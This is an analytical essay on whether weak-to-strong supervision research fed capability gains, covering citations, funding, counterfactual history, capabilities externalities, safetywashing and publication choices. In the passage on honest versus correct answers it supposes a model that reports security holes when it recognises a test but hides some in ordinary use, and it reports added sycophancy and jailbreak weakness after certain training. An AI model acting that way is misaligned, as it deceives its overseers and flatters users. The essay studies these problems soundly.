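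Bansal and colleagues call their approach "weak-to-strong improvement" and present it as a new paradigm. They explain that earlier weak-to-strong work tried to recover a strong model's full ability from weak data, whereas they wanted to raise that ability further. They credit earlier work for the parts of their method. The procedure of generating solutions, keeping those with correct answers and training on them comes from STaR, a 2022 method. The estimate of the computation required comes from a 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale, and the measure of coverage comes from a 2021 paper on code generation.

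Feng and colleagues put "weak-to-strong generalization" in their title and share its goal of eliciting a strong model's ability instead of making it imitate a weak one. But they describe most existing weak-to-strong methods as keeping the student near its supervisor's level, and they propose the log-ratio as a way to avoid this. Their practical motive was the cost of repeating reinforcement learning on every new large model.

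Geng and colleagues mention the OpenAI experiments when they discuss how people might one day train superhuman models. They credit the idea behind delta learning to two papers from 2024 and to their own pilot experiment, which used answers from weaker models. In one of the papers, Yao and co-authors trained models to prefer a less wrong answer over a more wrong one. In the other, Zhu and co-authors used the difference between a 1.5B model before and after alignment to align a 7B model.

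Zhu and co-authors call their method weak-to-strong preference optimisation, which suggests that they had the OpenAI experiments in mind. Feng and colleagues name it as the closest work to their own. Burns and colleagues may therefore have influenced delta learning and Direct On-Policy Distillation indirectly, and Olmo 3 at one further remove. Counting only direct citations would miss this kind of influence, but each extra step also leaves more room for other influences.

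Sun and colleagues come closest to using part of the original experiment. They treat a model trained on problems of every difficulty as a ceiling, and cite Burns and colleagues and Hase and colleagues for that convention. This is a minor borrowing, because researchers routinely compare a new method with ordinary training on all the data. Sun and colleagues decided against using a measure like PGR because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat the ceiling. In one set of their results, the easy-trained model scored 28.8% after fine-tuning and 34.0% after reinforcement learning, while a model fine-tuned on all levels scored 31.4%. With 28.8% as the floor and 31.4% as the ceiling, reinforcement learning would have recovered 5.2/2.6, or 200%, of the gap.

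Other academic work drew much more on the OpenAI team's experiments. Yang, Ma and Liu kept the three-step design and reported PGR, Yuan and colleagues used a modified PGR, and Wen and colleagues scored their Claude agents by PGR. Without the OpenAI experiments, these studies would have needed a different design or at least a different measure.

### Money

Sun and colleagues state that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and a Microsoft research initiative supported their work. The Superalignment grants paid outside researchers to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. So money for safety research helped pay for experiments that raised scores on competition mathematics, a more concrete link than most of the citations provide.

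The acknowledgement doesn't give the size of the grant or what it paid for. It also lists a Google fellowship, a US National Science Foundation grant and support from Convergent Research, each for one researcher. With this many sources of support, the project might have gone ahead without any one of them. The stated purpose of the work was to supervise models on tasks that people cannot judge, which a safety funder would want to support. The higher scores in mathematics were both the evidence that the method worked and a capability gain.

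The other teams had different backing, and none of them mentions the Superalignment grants. Geng and colleagues thank public funders in the United States and Singapore, Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme, and Google. Two of the five researchers on the Bansal paper did the work during internships at Google. Feng and colleagues worked at a laboratory that Tsinghua University runs with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

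### People

People can carry a method from one project to another without citing anything. Delta learning is the clearest example. Two of the seven researchers who proposed it, Scott Geng and Hamish Ivison, were core contributors to Olmo 3, and two more, Maarten Sap and Pang Wei Koh, are listed as Olmo 3 authors. So are all five people whom Geng and colleagues thank for discussions and proofreading. Having several of the method's inventors on the team probably did more to get it into Olmo 3 than any published paper could have.

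But this is a link between two capability projects. A link to safety research would run through the twelve researchers who wrote the Burns and colleagues paper, and their earlier publications show movement in the opposite direction, with some of them working on measuring and improving reasoning before they worked on weak supervision. Collin Burns helped create MATH, MMLU and APPS, three tests that researchers have since used to measure capability gains from weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard methods. Bowen Baker, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper from earlier in 2023 about training verifiers to check mathematical reasoning. Sun and colleagues took their human step labels from that project.

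To show that weak-to-strong ideas were later used in a commercial model, one would need a developer's own list of contributors that places one of the twelve researchers on a training team. Even that would not be enough, because these researchers knew a great deal about training language models, and the list would not show which part of that knowledge they used.

If the safety research led to these uses anywhere, it was most likely at OpenAI, which ran the 2023 experiments and later trained GPT-4.5 on data derived from smaller models. The connection is plausible, but OpenAI credits no earlier work in its short description of that training.

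### What would probably have happened anyway

Student models were becoming more accurate than their training labels years before 2023. In 2019, Xie and co-authors introduced noisy-student training, in which an image classifier labels many unlabelled photographs. A classifier of equal or greater size then trains on those labels, with noise added, and becomes more accurate than its teacher. In 2022, Zelikman and co-authors introduced STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", in which language models learn from their own solutions. Feng and colleagues trace weak-to-strong generalisation to older research on learning from unlabelled data and from incorrect labels. The confidence loss also resembles an older technique called entropy minimisation, which rewards a model for making definite predictions.

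Most of the capability uses have predecessors of this kind. Researchers were using small models to select training data by 2020. In 2021, Cobbe and co-authors at OpenAI trained verifiers to choose among answers to grade-school math problems. Sun and colleagues assembled their method from existing verifiers, voting rules and reinforcement learning algorithms, most of which other researchers had developed to improve reasoning or chat models. They added the restriction to easy problems and a test of how well the verifiers worked on harder ones. Developers would almost certainly have used small data filters and learned verifiers without any research on weak-to-strong supervision.

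The case that training on a cheaper model's solutions could have developed without the safety research is nearly as strong, because other researchers were independently reaching similar conclusions. Bansal and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 showing that small models solve far more problems when they can make repeated attempts. In one of them, Hassid and co-authors found that a small model making repeated attempts could beat a larger model on coding tasks with the same amount of computation. They were choosing answers for users rather than producing training data, but STaR had already shown how to turn correct answers into training data. Combining the two ideas did not require a theory of superhuman oversight.

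The log-ratio methods also have a separate origin. They depend on the link between log-ratios and rewards, which DPO had already made popular. A version that steers a large base model with a small tuned one also dates from 2023. It is harder to tell whether the safety research led to delta learning, because one of the two predecessors it acknowledges uses the weak-to-strong name. But Geng and colleagues had their own pilot result, and they had a practical reason to follow it up because GPT-4o's judgements were expensive.

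One can reasonably argue that the safety research mattered more than this. Before these methods became common, researchers usually assumed that a model needed data from a source at least as good as itself. Bansal et al. and Geng et al. both present their results as contradicting that assumption. The OpenAI results could have persuaded other researchers that weak data was worth trying, and those researchers might not have thought to cite the paper for that. The paper appeared at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences, so capability researchers could easily have seen it.

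The safety research probably led to these uses to some extent, and NVIDIA's account is direct evidence of one case. But Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers had preferred strong teachers because earlier comparisons took the same number of solutions from each model, which favours the strong one. Someone who wanted to save compute could have compared the models on equal compute budgets without first becoming optimistic about weak supervision.

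A paper can also influence a use by making it happen sooner. If NVIDIA would have adopted its procedure six months later without the OpenAI paper, the paper is responsible for six months of earlier use, not for everything achieved with the procedure afterwards. Where several groups were already working on the same idea, the time gained was probably short.

The later work therefore took fairly little directly from the safety research. Yang, Ma and Liu, and others, took the three-step experiment or PGR from Burns and colleagues. NVIDIA took a name and says it also took inspiration. Sun and colleagues received money from a safety programme. Of these cases, Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was the most direct test of a method in a leading developer's own training system, and it produced no measurable improvement. Olmo 3's preference stage did bring a measured gain, but its connection to the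 OpenAI experiments is indirect at best.

### A study that would settle it

The seven works were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show how common each kind of citation is. No one appears to have systematically counted how often capability papers draw on safety research. A study that did so could combine four kinds of evidence.

The simplest part would be a larger version of the table above. Researchers would collect every paper that cites Burns and colleagues, Sun and colleagues or Hase and colleagues, and record which report higher scores or cheaper training. Two readers would then independently sort the sentences that contain the citations. With a random sample of 400 papers, a share of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

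They would also search for distinctive parts of the safety work, such as the confidence loss, PGR or OpenAI's released code. These are better evidence than the phrase "weak-to-strong", which people can borrow without using the work itself. The search should include papers that cite none of the safety work, since some may use its methods without credit.

Estimating how much of this work would have happened without the OpenAI experiments requires a comparison over time. Suppose that after the experiments were published in December 2023, the number of papers that train a strong model on a weaker model's output rose from 10 to 40 per quarter, while papers on models learning from their own output rose from 20 to 60. If the first group had also tripled, it would have reached 30, so the OpenAI experiments might explain up to 10 of the 40. This estimate assumes that the two fields would otherwise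 have grown at the same rate, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with several other fields.

None of this would cover methods that companies do not publish. To study those, researchers would have to interview the people who built the models and ask for dated design notes or internal proposals. Memories are less reliable than these documents, because someone who read the OpenAI paper in 2024 may misremember it as the source of an idea they already had.

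## Does capability use count against doing or publishing this research?

Capability use counts against this research, but only slightly on the published evidence. It justifies more care over what researchers measure and which tasks they choose, but is a weak reason to stop the work or keep it secret. Most experiments so far measure only whether the student model gets more answers right, so they can't show whether the training also made it safer.

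### Capabilities externalities

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for a gain in general ability that comes from work meant for safety. They worry that such gains bring dangerous systems sooner. One of their examples is research on making models more truthful, which can predictably make them more capable in general.

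Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to report capabilities externalities alongside safety results, and to show that their work improves the balance between the two, which they loosely call a "safety-capabilities ratio". They also suggest the more cautious standard of avoiding gains in general ability altogether.

Taken literally, a ratio gives odd answers. Suppose one project brings safety research forward by a day and has no effect on capability, while another brings safety forward by 60 days and capability forward by one. The small project has an infinite ratio, but most people would prefer the large one. Subtraction works better:

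net value = days of safety progress − w × days of capability progress

Here w is the number of days of safety progress needed to make up for one day of faster capability. The large project is better if w is below 59. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and researchers tend to overrate the safety value of their own work. Those are fair reasons to prefer the more cautious standard, but it would also rule out the large project to avoid a single day of faster capability.

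Measuring a capabilities externality also requires a comparison with what the student could do before training, and PGR leaves that out. If prompting the student already gets a better score than training it with weak supervision, the developer gains nothing from the training, and its capabilities externality is zero, however high the PGR.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored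 so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of chat answers, judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
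| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as their alignment benchmarks. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and MT-Bench tracked general ability at least that closely. GPQA and QuALITY, which researchers use in experiments on scalable oversight, did too. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing."

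The method compares different models, so it can't show how a technique changes a single model. This limit matters for GPQA because the benchmark is meant for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and a model's unaided score is weak evidence of whether they can. The 77.7% correlation is a good reason not to treat a higher GPQA score as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that every oversight experiment using GPQA is capability research.

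One remedy is to hold the model constant and compare training methods. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers would keep following this rule once a benchmark became popular, because they could raise their scores more easily by using a better model. PGR follows the rule, since it compares versions of the same student. But it usually relies on test accuracy, so a higher PGR can still reflect only a gain in capability.

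The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations. Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as methods change. The sycophancy result has some later support from Olmo 3, where a training stage meant to raise benchmark scores also made the model give in to users more often. But that is a change within one model family, so it doesn't replicate a correlation across 26 models.

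### The case against the research

For many tasks, developers have a capable pretrained model and enough computing power but no reliable way to grade answers. A method that gets good results from unreliable grades removes that limit, whatever the task. Ren and colleagues describe a version of this argument, in which oversight research is "late-stage capabilities" work because developers will need better feedback once ordinary human labels no longer suffice. They list it among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable without measurement.

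Developers can also use a safety method for purposes other than safety. Suppose safety researchers find a loss function that gets a model to report security holes its reviewers would miss. A company could use the same loss to train a model to be better at trading stocks or hacking, and it would not need to test whether the model was honest.

The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects to the goal of supervising models beyond human judgement. Its author thinks people should not build an "AI CEO", a system that makes decisions they cannot evaluate. They should instead align AI on simpler tasks that people can judge without AI help, and build broad agreement against going further. On this view, the research is mostly capability research, because it helps developers build systems that nobody should build.

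The author later added that circularity was the bigger problem. If people rely on a safe assistant to help them check whether a system can be trusted, they first need a safe assistant, and nobody has shown how to build one. This objection is strong for a chain of models in which each supervises the next, but weaker when people label the training examples themselves, because the weak teacher is then human.

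A commenter under the post asked why safety researchers should do this work, since companies will have strong commercial reasons to pursue training beyond human feedback once it becomes practical. The commenter would support narrower research, such as getting superhuman supervision on questions of human wellbeing.

### Replies to the case

Burns and colleagues presented usefulness with current models as an advantage of their approach, which is one reply to this objection. Competing companies have a reason to skip a safety method that makes their products worse. If weak supervision makes models follow instructions better and more cheaply, developers will adopt it without anyone having to persuade them.

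Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further in a January 2023 interview, describing capabilities and alignment as "almost the same thing" and saying that progress on each had helped the other (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*). Ren and colleagues' results count against so strong a claim. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew much more that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Even where safety and capability improve together, reaching the same combination of the two a year earlier is no improvement, because what matters is how safe a model is by the time it has a dangerous ability.

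Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2023 OpenAI experiments, treats elicitation as the research problem itself. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he asks how to bring out everything a model can do on tasks with no clear-cut answer, such as judging whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Getting a model's best judgement on such questions requires eliciting an ability, so some capability gain is unavoidable.

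That is a good answer to the demand for zero externalities, but it doesn't justify every choice of task. Researchers can study whether a model reports harm without trying to raise its score on competition mathematics. But the choice of task offers limited protection, because a method developed for one task often works on another.

Another commenter under *Quick thoughts* argued that the danger comes mainly from building more capable models, whether or not anyone trains them to do complicated work. If people keep building larger models but can train them only on results they can observe, such as profits or test scores, the models will get better and better at manipulating those results. On this view, a norm against training very capable models would do more good than a norm against learning to supervise them. The post's author replied that the two norms are compatible, since both depend on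 people being worried and coordinated enough to accept them.

The remaining reply is that the gains are small or would have come anyway. The history in the previous section supports this for most of the techniques, and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no measurable gain. *Quick thoughts* accepts that "someone else will do it" can sometimes justify oversight research, but urges extreme caution with the argument. One researcher's decision can affect what others consider acceptable, and the argument may suddenly stop being true.

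Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the argument more firmly. Conjecture, an AI safety company, holds that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up public progress. It criticizes people who advance capabilities intentionally, whereas most of the gains at issue here are side effects. The distinction isn't always clear, though. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* discusses deliberately speeding up abilities that would help with alignment. One commenter disagreed with the post's conclusion but accepted that capabilities externalities are "non-zero" and that developing advanced AI sooner is bad.

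The claim that a method would have appeared anyway also weakens the case for doing the research. If publishing a method brings its capability use forward by only a few months, it brings the safety benefit forward by no more than that, unless the researchers learn something developers would not have looked for. Safety researchers are most likely to do this by measuring honesty, sycophancy and hidden failures, which a developer interested only in scores could ignore.

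### Does a more accurate model also behave as intended?

Safety researchers who study weak-to-strong supervision want models to give honest answers, ones that match what the model treats as true. But most of their experiments measure whether the answers are correct, meaning that they match the facts.

Suppose a model learns to review code from people who miss subtle security holes. It might learn to report every hole it can detect, or only the holes that a reviewer would notice. Or it might report subtle holes when it recognises a test, but stay silent about some of them in ordinary use. A test with known answers can expose a model that reports only what reviewers would notice, because it scores lower. The test can't distinguish a model that always reports the holes it detects from one that does so only during tests.

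Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a single score can hide the difference. Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions and always claims to be 60% sure. Model B is right on 90% and always claims to be certain. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

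A: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

B: 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10

B gets the better score even though A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly and B's confidence is too high. A would do better on calibration error alone, which is 0 for A and 0.10 for B. Across the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. They also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models.

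Burns and colleagues' confidence loss may carry a similar risk. It pulls a student towards a definite yes or no, so it could improve accuracy while making the student's stated confidence less reliable. Researchers who use it should report calibration error as well as PGR.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both ability and some form of intended behaviour. In the Tülu 3 experiment of Geng and colleagues, the best pair of small models raised the student's benchmark scores but made the student much easier to jailbreak. Training on the original data raised ability almost as much, weakened jailbreak resistance less and reduced sycophancy. Similar gains in ability can come with different changes in behaviour, depending on the training data.

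A model can also reach right answers through faulty reasoning, as Rahman and colleagues found with the Llama model they tested. Bansal and colleagues saw no increase in this fault among their student models, so weak supervision doesn't always pass it on, but they could not have learned this from accuracy alone.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a student that can answer correctly still does so when its teacher rewards something else. Researchers could test this with questions that the student already answers correctly when users don't pressure it. They would train the student on labels from a teacher that sometimes agrees with a user's mistake, then measure how often the student corrects mistaken users. A second copy, trained on truthful labels, would provide the ceiling. If the teacher corrected mistaken users 50% of the time, the student 58% and the second copy 90%, the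 student would have recovered 8 of the 40 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, or 20% of the gap in honesty. If the same method recovered 60% of the gap in accuracy, it would be much better at raising capability than at making the model honest.

### Publishing, delaying and sharing

Publishing a method makes it available to every developer, including those with no interest in safety, but it also lets other researchers find the method's faults. Blank and colleagues could trace Olmo 3's sycophancy to one part of its training because they had access to the training data. OpenAI published only a brief description of how smaller models helped train GPT-4.5, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-4.5 learned similar behavior.

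Keeping a method secret does not stop its inventor from using it. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons a company might withhold safety work, and one is to keep a capability gain for itself and away from competitors. In that case, the company still uses the method to improve capabilities, and everyone else loses the safety benefit. Other teams may repeat the work, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the companies have already studied. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thinks companies probably don't want to publish scalable oversight research by default, because it is so useful for capabilities.

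How much they withhold is uncertain. The post quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, described pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said the Superalignment team, which ran the weak-to-strong experiments, had mostly been free to publish. These are a few people's recollections. Companies also leave work unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

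A delay is easier to justify if it gives researchers time to test a method's safety or find a defence against its misuse. The post cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Such an embargo may slow capability use elsewhere, but only until another group finds the method. If that happens after four months, the last two months withhold only the original team's evidence. The embargo also makes safety researchers outside the company wait.

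Sharing research with selected groups could avoid some of these drawbacks. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Based on the public description, the agreement does not appear to cover alignment techniques, and it is unclear how binding it is. A commenter pointed out that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are an easy way to get good publicity, and the post's author agreed that the Forum needed more independent checking.

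Such an arrangement also has a drawback for weak-to-strong methods, because its members are among the companies best placed to use a new training method to make a more capable model. Sharing the method with independent safety researchers instead would allow outside tests without giving it directly to competitors, but the results would be harder for anyone else to verify, and the method might still leak.

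Researchers can report capability effects, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, whichever of these choices they make. For a weak-to-strong method, a useful report would compare the trained student with the same model given a good prompt, and with the same model given the best ordinary training at equal cost. It would also measure calibration, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks before and after training. These tests take time and money, and reporting a large gain could attract developers who want only the gain. Most of the methods here resemble techniques that developers already know, so the benefit of outside checking probably outweighs that risk. The case for a delay is much stronger if a new method produces a large gain on a leading model and nobody has tested how it changes the model's behaviour.
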